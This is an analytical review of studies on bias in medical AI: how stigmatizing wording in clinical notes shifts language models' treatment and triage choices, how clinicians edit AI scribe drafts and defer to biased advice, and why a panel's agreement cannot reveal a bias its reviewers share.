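Huang and colleagues found that stigmatizing language affected the models' answers far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. They conclude that the main source of unfairness in medical AI is shifting from explicit demographic prejudice to wording. The comparison is uneven, because changing the patient's race alters only a word or two, while the stigmatizing versions alter up to 21 passages. Still, the result shows that a developer could test for bias by swapping the race in each note, find almost no difference, and still have a model that responds strongly to words like "claims" and "insists".

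If those words are more common in Black patients' notes, such a model will treat Black patients worse on average without using their race. The size of the gap depends on how common the words are. Suppose one doubting term lowers a patient's chance of the right treatment by 20 percentage points. Beach and colleagues found such terms in 1.09% of notes about Black patients and 0.72% of notes about White patients, which would give a racial gap of only 0.07 points. In the Chicago study, about 11% of Black patients and 4% of White patients had a negative descriptor in their notes. If each had the same effect, the gap would be 1.4 points. The harm would fall mostly on a small number of patients, and it would be large for each of them.

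### Whether less treatment is worse treatment

The treatment score gives more points for doing more, even though that is not always better for the patient. The patient with knee pain walks normally, has no significant swelling and has not started one of the therapies his doctor recommended. A physician could reasonably hold off on both a scan and a surgical referral, but doing so scores zero. The top score for the sickle cell patient requires four times the middle dose of hydromorphone, and a later entry in his note describes him as asleep but easy to wake. That dose may suit someone who takes opioids every day, but it carries a risk of oversedation.

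The cirrhosis case has a firmer standard for judging a model's answer. The patient's blood results give a score of about 16 on MELD, the usual scale for the severity of liver disease, and specialists commonly consider a transplant evaluation at scores of 15 or higher. A model that drops the referral because the clinician wrote that the patient "claims" to have stopped drinking is probably making a mistake.

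There is also an argument that does not depend on knowing the right treatment. If two notes contain the same facts, the right treatment is the same for both, so a model that gives different answers must be wrong at least once. But this works only if the facts really are the same. Vital signs and laboratory results are identical in each pair, and Huang and colleagues state that only the subjective framing differs. Several other details change as well:

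- As in the 2018 experiment, only the neutral sickle cell note gives the number of pain crises a year. The patient "sometimes" needs extra oxycodone in that note, but "frequently overuses" it and runs out early in the stigmatizing one, which also has him swearing at a nurse.
- The neutral fibromyalgia patient hopes that pregabalin will let him exercise. In the stigmatizing note, he refuses to try exercise unless he gets a drug for the pain.
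- The cirrhosis patient "appears fatigued" in one note and "fatigued and irritable" in the other, where he is also uncooperative with the neurological examination. In someone with liver failure, irritability can be an early sign that the disease is affecting the brain.

Some of these changes could justify a different decision, though not always a less intensive one. The liver patient's irritability is, if anything, a reason for more care. The result for language expressing doubt is the most convincing, because changing "has remained abstinent" to "claims to have remained abstinent" adds no event or symptom. This kind of language also lowered treatment scores the most.

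### Longer reasoning and rewriting the note

For each condition, the researchers tried two remedies on the model with the largest treatment drop: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia.

The first remedy was to set the model's step-by-step reasoning to its highest level. This reduced the drop in treatment scores but did not remove it, and it helped less as the number of stigmatizing phrases rose. For Gemini on the cirrhosis note, the benefit almost disappeared when the note contained the most stigmatizing phrases. Jia and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the associations they measured.

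The second remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then choose a treatment based on that version. The prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning, and told the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. This worked less well than longer reasoning. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores by much.

Huang and colleagues infer that models struggle to recognize stigmatizing language even though it influences them. Another possible explanation is the prompt. The stigmatizing sickle cell note does not give the number of pain crises, so a model told not to add information cannot restore it. A model told to keep clinical facts may also turn "frequently overuses oxycodone" into a politer sentence about frequent overuse. The rewritten note would then still differ from the neutral original, even if the model had recognized the stigmatizing language.

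Other evidence suggests that recognizing the language is not the main obstacle. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports 97.2% accuracy for a fine-tuned Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models. However, that model was trained specifically for this task, while the four models that rewrote the notes were given only a prompt.

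### Why a model might respond to wording

When stigmatizing language changes a model's answer, the change does not show where the model learned that response. General-purpose chatbots mostly lack hospital notes in their pretraining data, and they could respond to stigmatizing language without having been trained on any such notes. In ordinary English, "he claims" signals doubt, and a model that learns English will pick that up from novels and news reports.

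A model may also treat the wording as evidence about the patient. Giving the remark some weight can be reasonable, because the clinician who wrote "uncooperative" saw the patient and the model did not. It becomes a bias when the remark is unfair, or when clinicians make such remarks more readily about some groups than others.

An experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would train one copy of a general model on unedited hospital notes and another on the same notes with the stigmatizing language neutralized. The developer would then test both copies on the pairs of notes from *Artificial Intolerance*. If the first copy reacted more strongly than the second, the stigmatizing language in its training must have caused the difference. If both reacted as strongly as the original model, hospital notes would not be the cause, and removing such language from the training data would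 do little to reduce the effect.

### Emergency triage with a known outcome

Emergency departments use triage to decide who needs care first, and hospitals later learn whether a patient got worse. Researchers can therefore check triage decisions against outcomes, an independent reference that *Artificial Intolerance* lacks. Philip Jarrett, an emergency physician, and colleagues did this in an npj Digital Medicine study, described in UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

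The researchers used emergency department records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and from Stanford Medicine to pair patients whose conditions had seemed about equally severe on arrival. Three open-source models predicted which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should come first. All three identified the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance.

The team then added details about age, mental health, substance use and past visits to the emergency department. Stigmatizing details often changed the order in which the models prioritized patients. Some of the strongest effects came from describing a patient as a frequent visitor and from mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies. Both made the models more likely to give lower priority to patients who were at higher risk.

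That is stronger evidence of harm than a lower treatment score, because these patients did get worse, but it is weaker evidence about wording, because some comparisons change the facts as well as the wording. One compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These are different medical situations, and a physician would want to know which was true. Another compares "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", which is a count and contains no judgmental words.

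The study therefore tests how models respond to stigmatized facts as well as stigmatizing language, and the two call for different remedies. A hospital can replace "frequent flyer" with a neutral phrase, but it can hardly delete the number of visits from the record. A model that moved a patient down the queue for injecting heroin on the day of the visit would still be making a medical mistake, even though the detail was factual, because injecting heroin brings risks of overdose and infection.

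*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) used a similar approach with 32 patient characteristics, each in a positive and a negative form, and records from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data. It also found discriminatory behavior. Without a neutral version for comparison, however, a researcher can't tell whether the positive description raised a patient's priority or the negative one lowered it.

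### Stigmatizing language in models' own text

In August 2026, Yang, Gu and colleagues released a study of what 107 models wrote while reasoning through each of 35 clinical tasks that used real clinical data. They searched the models' reasoning for stigmatizing terms with software that a psychiatrist had validated. The main results appear in Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026).

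Such terms appeared at least once in 84% of the combinations, although the average rates were only about 2%. These figures are compatible because a model that uses a stigmatizing term in 2% of its answers has an 84% chance of using one at least once in about 90 answers. So nearly every model produces this language occasionally, but few produce it often. The highest rate for any combination was 33%.

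| Type of model | Average rate of stigmatizing language |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 2.35% |
| Non-reasoning | 1.70% |
| Open-source | 1.97% |
| Proprietary | 1.60% |
| Medical | 1.80% |
| General-purpose | 2.00% |

Medical and general-purpose models did not differ significantly in their rates of stigmatizing language. If hospital and medical text were the main source of that language, the medical models would presumably have had the higher rate. Reasoning models may have a higher rate than others partly because they write more and so have more chances to use a listed term. This would also explain how longer reasoning could improve treatment choices in *Artificial Intolerance* while reasoning models use more stigmatizing words here.

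The models amplified the bias in the original notes in only about 20% of combinations, although Yesil Science concludes that AI "multiplies" human flaws. In the rest, they presumably used stigmatizing language no more than the clinicians had. Repeating a clinician's "noncompliant" in a summary is a different fault from introducing a new stigmatizing word.

Combinations with more stigmatizing language also had lower accuracy. The correlation was −0.30, so the two measures share about 9% of their variation. The website presents the lower accuracy as a consequence of using such language, but hard tasks and weak models could each produce both more errors and more careless wording without one causing the other.

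At rates this low, the detection software's mistakes also matter. If 1% of answers contained stigmatizing language and the software wrongly flagged another 1%, the measured rate would be 2%, and half of the flagged answers would be harmless. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) describes this kind of error in a study that used language models as detectors. The models erred most often on long, dense notes, where they mistook neutral descriptions of complex illness for judgmental language. The software in the larger study may not share this weakness, but reasoning about real patients contains many such descriptions.

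Rates are much higher when the subject is addiction. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes a study in which more than 35% of models' answers about alcohol and drug use contained stigmatizing language. The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* cites what is probably the same study as finding that models wrote "addict" and "alcoholic" especially often when the user had done so first. In those cases, the stigmatizing output partly reflects the models' sensitivity to the user's wording. The review also cites work in which models used such terms unprompted, which suggests learned bias.

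### Polite wording and unchanged decisions

Prompts can remove much of this language. In the study of 107 models, instructions to avoid it lowered its rate by 92% in the best case, without reducing clinical performance. Targeted prompts also reduced it substantially in the Mass General Brigham study.

These results come from counting words in the models' text, whereas *Artificial Intolerance*, where rewriting failed, scored treatment choices. Both findings can hold, because a model can stop writing "drug-seeking" and still recommend ketorolac for a patient who needs an opioid.

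A model's final answer can also show less stigma than the reasoning behind it. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, argue that multiple-choice tests miss stigma for this reason, and they used clinicians' expertise to classify the stigmatizing language in models' intermediate steps. A clinician who sees only a politely worded recommendation misses one of the few visible signs that it may be flawed.

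Some of the newest tests also measure politeness. *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* compared models' answers about sexually transmitted infections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4 for destigmatizing language. Both are successors to models in *Artificial Intolerance*, but this comparison rated the language they write, not how they respond to a stigmatizing note.

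Huang and colleagues' experiment also predates GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so its results may not hold for the models clinicians use now. The researchers have published their notes, prompts and code, so anyone with access to the newer models could repeat the test.

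## What happens when clinicians review biased AI output

A clinician who uses an ambient scribe has to check the draft before signing the note, and could remove any stigmatizing language then. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues examined whether clinicians do this by comparing drafts with signed text from outpatient clinics of the University of California, Irvine, which piloted scribes from two companies between late 2023 and mid-2025. They searched both versions for 251 terms from earlier lists of stigmatizing language and found at least one in 21.4% of draft sections and 24.0% of signed ones.

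### The words clinicians added and removed

The scribes drafted notes in sections, such as the history of the present illness or the assessment and plan. The 66,297 sections fall into four groups:

| | No listed term when signed | Listed term when signed |
|---|---|---|
| No listed term in draft | 48,016 (72.4%) | 4,074 (6.1%) |
| Listed term in draft | 2,371 (3.6%) | 11,836 (17.9%) |

Clinicians added a listed term to 4,074 sections that had none and removed every listed term from 2,371 sections that had at least one. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand studies.

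Clinicians removed all listed terms from 16.7% of the drafts that had any, and added one to 7.8% of the drafts that had none. The number of notes with a listed term still rose because drafts without one were almost four times as common.

Clinicians removed 4,014 individual terms and added 7,253. The signed sections were only 2% longer than the drafts, so extra length explains little of the increase. Nearly all the additions were in the history and in the assessment and plan, where clinicians do most of their interpreting.

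The researchers excluded another 32,034 drafts that had no signed text for comparison. If some clinicians discarded those drafts because of the wording, the study could not count that as review.

### Whether the added words were stigmatizing

Many of the 251 terms are ordinary medical vocabulary. "Control", as in "blood pressure control", made up about a third of all matches in the drafts. "Failure" matches "heart failure", and "states" often introduces what a patient said. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting terms does not capture how a sentence uses them.

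Leaving out every form of these three words leaves 4,194 additions and 2,470 removals, so the imbalance does not depend on them. But it does depend on a few others:

| Term | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1,176 | 67 |
| Apparently | 853 | 8 or fewer |
| Declined, declines | 887 | 260 |
| Failure, failed, fails | 703 | 260 |
| Control, controls, uncontrolled | 1,180 | 1,217 |
| Believes | 481 | 619 |
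| Unsure | 252 | 474 |
| Reluctant | 134 | 35 |
| Refused | 109 | 12 |

Excluding "apparently" and "declined" as well leaves about 2,450 additions and 2,200 removals, which is close to even. "Declined" is a weak sign of stigma because writing guides often recommend it over "refused".

"Apparently" is harder to dismiss because it can cast doubt on a patient's account, and it appeared at most 38 times in the drafts but 1,148 times in the signed sections. But a clinician who writes that a patient "apparently had surgery in 2015" may only mean that the clinic has no record of the operation.

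Some additions may restore what the patient said. If a patient says "I think it was a stroke" and the draft reads "history of stroke", a careful clinician will put the uncertainty back. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 Irvine clinicians about their edits. Their reasons included correcting overconfident statements made without evidence, reducing legal risk and meeting billing standards. A billing standard could explain why they added the diagnostic term "morbid obesity" 100 times and removed it only 10 times.

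A companion study of uncertain wording, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), supports this explanation. In it, clinicians' edits added hedging more often than they removed it. The size of the change differed between the two vendors, possibly because one vendor's drafts were worded more confidently and needed more hedging.

Clinicians may also replace the lay phrasing that AI drafts often use with clinical terms, as Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, however, wording was rarely the main concern. Eight coders reviewed the notes from 200 encounters and found edits to orders in 40.0%, to symptoms in 30.3% and to language style in 7.2%.

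A few of the added terms are rarely used neutrally. Clinicians added "unreliable" 13 times, "adamant" 12 times and "poor historian" 11 times. They also removed "drunk" 13 times and "skeptical" 12 times, and all of these counts are small among 66,297 sections. The study is therefore good evidence that review did not reduce the listed terms overall, but much weaker evidence that clinicians made the notes more stigmatizing.

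The researchers did not break the results down by race, so the study does not show whether clinicians added "apparently" mostly to the notes of particular groups of patients. They also had no notes from before the clinics adopted scribes. If clinicians used more stigmatizing terms when they wrote notes from scratch, the scribes could have reduced this language overall, even though clinicians added some back while editing. Zhou and colleagues propose tracing terms from the audio of the visit to the signed note, which would show which additions came from the patient.

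### Signed notes as training data

Signed notes can be used to train the scribe, and later to train another model that the hospital builds from its records. The developer of that model may not know which sentences the scribe wrote, which a clinician wrote and which a clinician edited.

At least one vendor, OfficeEMR, tells clinicians that its scribe learns their edits and applies them "to your next drafts" (*Reviewing and Editing the Note*, a help page). The page does not specify whether this means retraining the model or just storing each clinician's preferences. Either method could have a similar effect on later drafts for a clinician who habitually adds "apparently". It is not clear whether the larger vendors train on signed notes. The Irvine researchers kept the names of their two vendors confidential under the clinics' contracts, so outsiders cannot check how those companies use the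 edits.

The Irvine figures give a rough idea of what such a loop could do. Let p be the share of drafts with a listed term. If clinicians clear 16.7% of those drafts and add a term to 7.8% of the others, the share after editing is

p′ = p × (1 − 0.167) + (1 − p) × 0.078

Starting from 21.4%, this gives 24.0%. Suppose the developer then retrains the scribe until its drafts contain listed terms as often as the signed notes did, and clinicians keep editing at the same rates. The share rises to about 26% after the next round of editing and 27% after the following one. It levels off where additions and removals balance, at 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.167), or about 32%, which is about one and a half times the starting share. If less attentive clinicians made half as many edits of each kind, the share would reach the same level more slowly.

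Developers can also learn from comments and ratings, but few clinicians provide them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 50,123 visits at a large hospital system in San Francisco where physicians could comment on the scribe's note. Physicians commented on the notes from 467 visits, or 0.93%. All the comments came from 55 of the 470 physicians, and one physician wrote 151 of them.

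Of the 390 comments the researchers kept as relevant to safety, 61 were about wording and how the note referred to the patient. They included complaints about misspelled names, wrong pronouns and inappropriate language, so some clinicians do notice how a draft describes people. Dai and colleagues warn that a lack of comments does not mean approval, because a physician may correct an error without reporting it.

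### Clinicians' decisions after biased advice

Reviewers also have to decide whether to follow a model's recommendation. Researchers have tested how clinicians do this by giving them deliberately biased or wrong advice. The best-known experiments predate today's language models.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 online experiment with 438 clinicians. Each clinician read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line about men in mental health emergencies. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or White and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

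One group of clinicians had no AI advice. The others saw advice from either an unbiased or a biased language model. The researchers made the biased model by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on just 2,000 short sentences, after which it suggested contacting the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation of what to do or a flag that only marked the call as carrying a risk of violence.

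The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. The last column compares calls where the model suggested the police with calls where it did not.

| Advice | Black vs. White men | Muslim vs. religion not mentioned | Police suggested vs. not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | n/a |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
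| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Without AI recommendations, clinicians showed no significant bias against Black or Muslim men. With biased recommendations, they called the police significantly more often for both groups. They followed the biased recommendations about as readily as the unbiased ones, so they do not seem to have noticed the bias. The 516 people without clinical training who took the same test responded similarly.

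Clinicians largely ignored the biased flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that a flag leaves more room for judgment than a recommendation does. They also note that the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, which may have made its flags look unreasonable. The evidence that flags prevent the racial gap is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for Black men in the group shown biased flags (0.76 to 1.65) includes the 1.54 that biased recommendations produced. A drawback of flags is that clinicians also followed the unbiased model less when it only flagged a risk.

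The finding that clinicians were unbiased without advice also calls for some caution. The summaries stated the man's race outright, which may have made participants more careful to avoid bias. The result might have been different if a name, a voice or a photograph had indicated his race instead.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read vignettes about patients with sudden respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some vignettes, the clinicians also saw predictions from a standard model or a systematically biased one. Half the clinicians also received explanations with the predictions,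 which were images showing what the model had relied on.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of advice added or took away.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about two points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance. They helped so little even though they exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

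Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

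Newer trials used chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six vignettes in mid-2025 with advice from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six vignettes. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 14.0 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

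Despite their training, the physicians were influenced by the errors, though they did not follow the advice blindly. They named the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group given sound advice. If the planted errors affected the leading diagnosis, physicians who always followed the advice could have scored at most 50%, so these physicians must have rejected at least half of the errors.

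Specialist knowledge may matter more than training in AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that much of this benefit was lost when the model's responses were biased.

Of these experiments, only the one by Adam and colleagues involved prejudice against a social group. The others show how clinicians respond to bad advice in general. Bad advice was also unusually common, appearing in half of the chatbot cases for one group and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Reviewers might defer more to a model that is almost always right, because they would have fewer reasons to stay alert.

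AI advice that favors neither group of patients can also leave a gap in physicians' accuracy between them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor with chest pain, either a White man or a Black woman reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions, consulted GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman.

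Goh and colleagues had checked that GPT-4's suggestions did not depend on the patient's race or gender. The physicians did better with the Black woman even before they saw the advice, contrary to an earlier study with the same videos, and the difference barely changed afterward. The researchers conclude that AI assistance did not introduce or worsen bias, but they tested only sound advice on one case, with 25 physicians in each group.

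### Who notices bias in a model's answers

Developers also ask people to rate answers directly for bias, without making any decision about a patient. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, compared three groups of raters on answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google:

- 11 physicians
- nine health equity experts, who study unfair differences in health and five of whom also had medical training
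- 262 members of the public, whom the researchers call consumers

The raters looked for six kinds of bias, including stereotypes, a failure to challenge a prejudiced question, and explanations that left out causes beyond a patient's control.

Physicians, health equity experts and consumers rated answers to 240 questions, including 140 ordinary medical questions and 100 that the researchers had written to provoke biased answers. Physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and health equity experts in 22.0%. When the researchers took the majority opinion on each answer, consumers reported more bias than either of the other groups. Among consumers, younger people reported more bias than older people, and Black participants reported more than White participants.

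The difference between physicians and equity experts varied with the questions. Across the seven sets of questions designed to expose bias, physicians reported bias in 14.1% of answers and equity experts in 12.6%. Physicians also found more bias than the experts did in answers to ordinary health searches. On a set of questions about health disparities in the United States, the experts more often noticed answers that were inaccurate for some groups or left them out. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look first for biological explanations and equity experts for social ones, while consumers may look first for what matches their own lives.

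The physicians and the experts differed more when they compared two answers to the same question, which is how developers usually collect data for a reward model. Raters saw answers to ordinary health searches from Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor, and chose the less biased one or called it a tie. Physicians called it a tie 96% of the time and the experts 79% of the time. The physicians' choices alone would therefore give a reward model very little information about bias.

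Consumers may have noticed real problems that professionals missed, or they may have flagged sound medical statements they lacked the knowledge to judge. Most answers had no independent reference, so a higher rate of reported bias does not show that a group was more accurate.

Five physicians and five equity experts rated responses to nine questions about racial myths in medicine, and both groups missed bias in some of the responses. In one, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, and only one physician and one equity expert marked it as biased. Most raters also accepted responses that recommended older formulas for kidney function, which adjust the result for race, over newer formulas that do not.

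Haste may have contributed. The median physician spent about 65 seconds on each item, and one physician rated 3,006 of them.

### Not seeing, agreeing and deferring

A reviewer can approve a biased answer because they don't see the bias, agree with it, or know the answer is wrong but defer to the model. These cases look the same in a log of approvals, but they need different remedies.

Suppose a reviewer would choose an amount of treatment h without help, the model recommends m, and the reviewer settles on a value between them, where w is the weight on the model:

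final = (1 − w) × h + w × m

Warning reviewers not to trust a biased model too much doesn't help those who share its bias. Suppose the right amount is 8 and the model recommends 5. A reviewer who would have chosen 8 but gives the model half the weight ends up at 6.5, and relying less on the model would bring the result closer to 8. A reviewer who would have chosen 5 anyway ends up at 5 however much weight they give the model.

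Deference best explains the results of the emergency experiment, because clinicians who had no advice made unbiased choices. It also fits the performance of the radiologists, who did well until the suggestions were wrong. The common proposal that reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the model's would not fully prevent deference. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial answered first and still changed their minds. They were usually right to do so, but reviewers cannot always tell good advice from bad.

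*Agreeing* is harder to demonstrate, because researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided alone. The vignette experiments on stigmatizing notes provide that part of the evidence, since the wording lowered readers' opinions of the patient when no AI was involved. The Irvine edits are also relevant, because a clinician who adds "poor historian" to a draft that did not contain it is neither overlooking the model's bias nor deferring to it.

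Human and machine biases can also build on each other. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) studied people who tend to ignore how common a condition is, and paired them with a model trained on data in which some outcomes were much rarer than others. Together, the two biases influenced decisions on a case even before people saw the model's advice, which suggests that people had absorbed something from earlier cases. The cases were fictitious and the participants may not have been clinicians, so this is only indirect evidence about medical review.

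Even a careful and fair reviewer can miss bias. Some bias shows only across many patients, as with the racial cues that 42 physicians could not detect in redacted notes. Each clinician in the emergency experiment saw only eight calls, too few to reveal that the model's suggestions depended on race. But the failed explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment show that making a problem visible may not be enough if the reviewer does not recognize it as one.

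Ratings alone are often not enough to tell these failures apart. A physician who did not mark the statement about skin thickness may have skimmed past it or believed it. Asking the physician directly whether skin thickness differs by race would show which happened and take little effort.

### Where review helped

Human review works well for some kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who has just seen the patient knows that the pain was in the left knee and can correct a draft that puts it in the right. The paper also warns that omissions are harder to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

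Clinicians caught some problems with wording too. At Irvine, they removed at least one listed term from 23.2% of the drafts that contained any. But checking a description of a person is harder than checking which knee hurt. A clinician's memory of the visit is an independent check on the knee, but not on whether the patient was exaggerating, because a clinician who thought so at the time will remember it that way.

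## Why agreement among reviewers does not reveal a bias they share

If one clinician's memory of a visit is a poor check on whether a patient exaggerated, a developer can ask several clinicians and combine their answers. Much of medical AI depends on developers averaging a panel's ratings and treating the result as correct if the panel mostly agrees. Averaging reduces random error but not shared bias, and shared bias can even make a panel agree more.

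### The limit of averaging

Suppose each reviewer's rating is the truth, plus a bias b that all the reviewers share, plus a random error that averages zero and has variance σ² (its average squared size). If the random errors are independent, the mean of k ratings has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/k

The error of the mean is b plus the average of the k random errors. Squaring that sum gives b², a cross term that averages to zero, and the square of the averaged random errors, which is σ²/k on average. Only the last part shrinks as the panel grows. With b = 0.5 and σ = 1:

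| Reviewers | From shared bias | From random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The total never falls below 0.25, no matter how many reviewers share the bias. Four reviewers without the bias would be enough to reach 0.25.

As with the five nurses, the spread of the reviewers' ratings does not reveal the bias they share. With 100 reviewers, the usual 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.2 on either side of the mean. The mean would be about 0.5 from the true value, so the interval would almost always exclude that value.

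Reviewers' random errors can also be correlated, perhaps because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If errors within a group have a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 raters are as informative as about 48 independent ones. Correlated errors make the average less precise, but they do not move it in a particular direction as a shared bias does.

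When reviewers share two biases in the same direction, the biases together add more to the squared error than the sum of what each would add alone. Biases of 0.3 and 0.2 would add 0.09 and 0.04 separately, but together they add 0.5², or 0.25. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes how this can happen when people judge on behalf of a group they don't belong to. Men who estimate how women would view an incident of harassment may overlook the women who are most sensitive to it, and may also apply their own higher threshold. A clinician who rates whether a sentence would offend a patient could make the same two mistakes.

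### How a shared penalty raises agreement

Measurement researchers distinguish reliability, whether reviewers give consistent answers, from validity, whether the answers measure the right thing. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education. Observers who count a student as engaged only when the student raises a hand can agree almost perfectly and still miss every student who is quietly paying attention.

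A bias against one group goes further, because it can increase the agreement. A common measure of agreement for numerical ratings is

agreement = V / (V + σ²)

Here V is the variance across patients of the part of the rating that all reviewers share. Without bias, V is the variance of the patients' true scores. Suppose every reviewer takes b points off for patients in group A, who make up a fraction p of all patients. If group A and the other patients have the same average true score, V rises by b²p(1 − p), because the penalty adds the same false difference between the groups to every reviewer's ratings.

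For example, suppose patients' true pain scores and reviewers' random errors each have a variance of 2. Agreement is then 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.50. If half the patients belong to group A and every reviewer scores them two points too low, the variance the reviewers share rises to 3, and agreement rises to 3 / (3 + 2), or 0.60. If every reviewer scored all patients two points too low, agreement would stay at 0.50.

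Agreement can fall, however, if group A is really in more pain, because the penalty then hides a true difference between patients. In this example, agreement would fall if group A's pain were more than one point worse on average.

The same arithmetic affects tests of whether a model can replace a human reviewer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that replaces one person's rating of each item with the model's and checks whether the panel still agrees about as well. By default, disagreement (1 minus agreement) may rise by at most a tenth. The researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt.

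In the pain example, three biased reviewers have an agreement of 0.60, so a panel that includes the model needs at least 0.56. By the measure that Omar and colleagues use, a large set of patients would give these results:

| Panel | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers who apply the penalty | 0.60 | n/a |
| Two of them and a model that always gives the true score | 0.53 | Fails |
| Two of them and a model that applies the penalty but makes no random errors | 0.69 | Passes |

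The perfect model fails because it disagrees with the reviewers about group A. A two-point penalty is large. With a one-point penalty, the perfect model would pass but still score lower than the biased one, at 0.58 against 0.63.

The test can't detect a bias that all annotators share because Omar and colleagues designed it to check whether a model preserves the signal annotators have in common. In their simulations, annotators' labels differ from the true label only by random noise, so the shared signal is the truth. They also suggest running the test separately for different groups of annotators, which could expose a bias that one group has and another lacks, but not one that every group has.

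### Physician agreement as the standard for medical AI

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests language models on health conversations. Another language model, GPT-4.1, usually scores their answers against written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, with both rates between 55% and 75%. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can stand in for a typical physician, but much weaker evidence that either of them is right.

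Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Overall, the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, presumably because they share a great deal of medical knowledge. But any bias they share would also make them agree more often, and we can't tell from the agreement rate how much is due to each.

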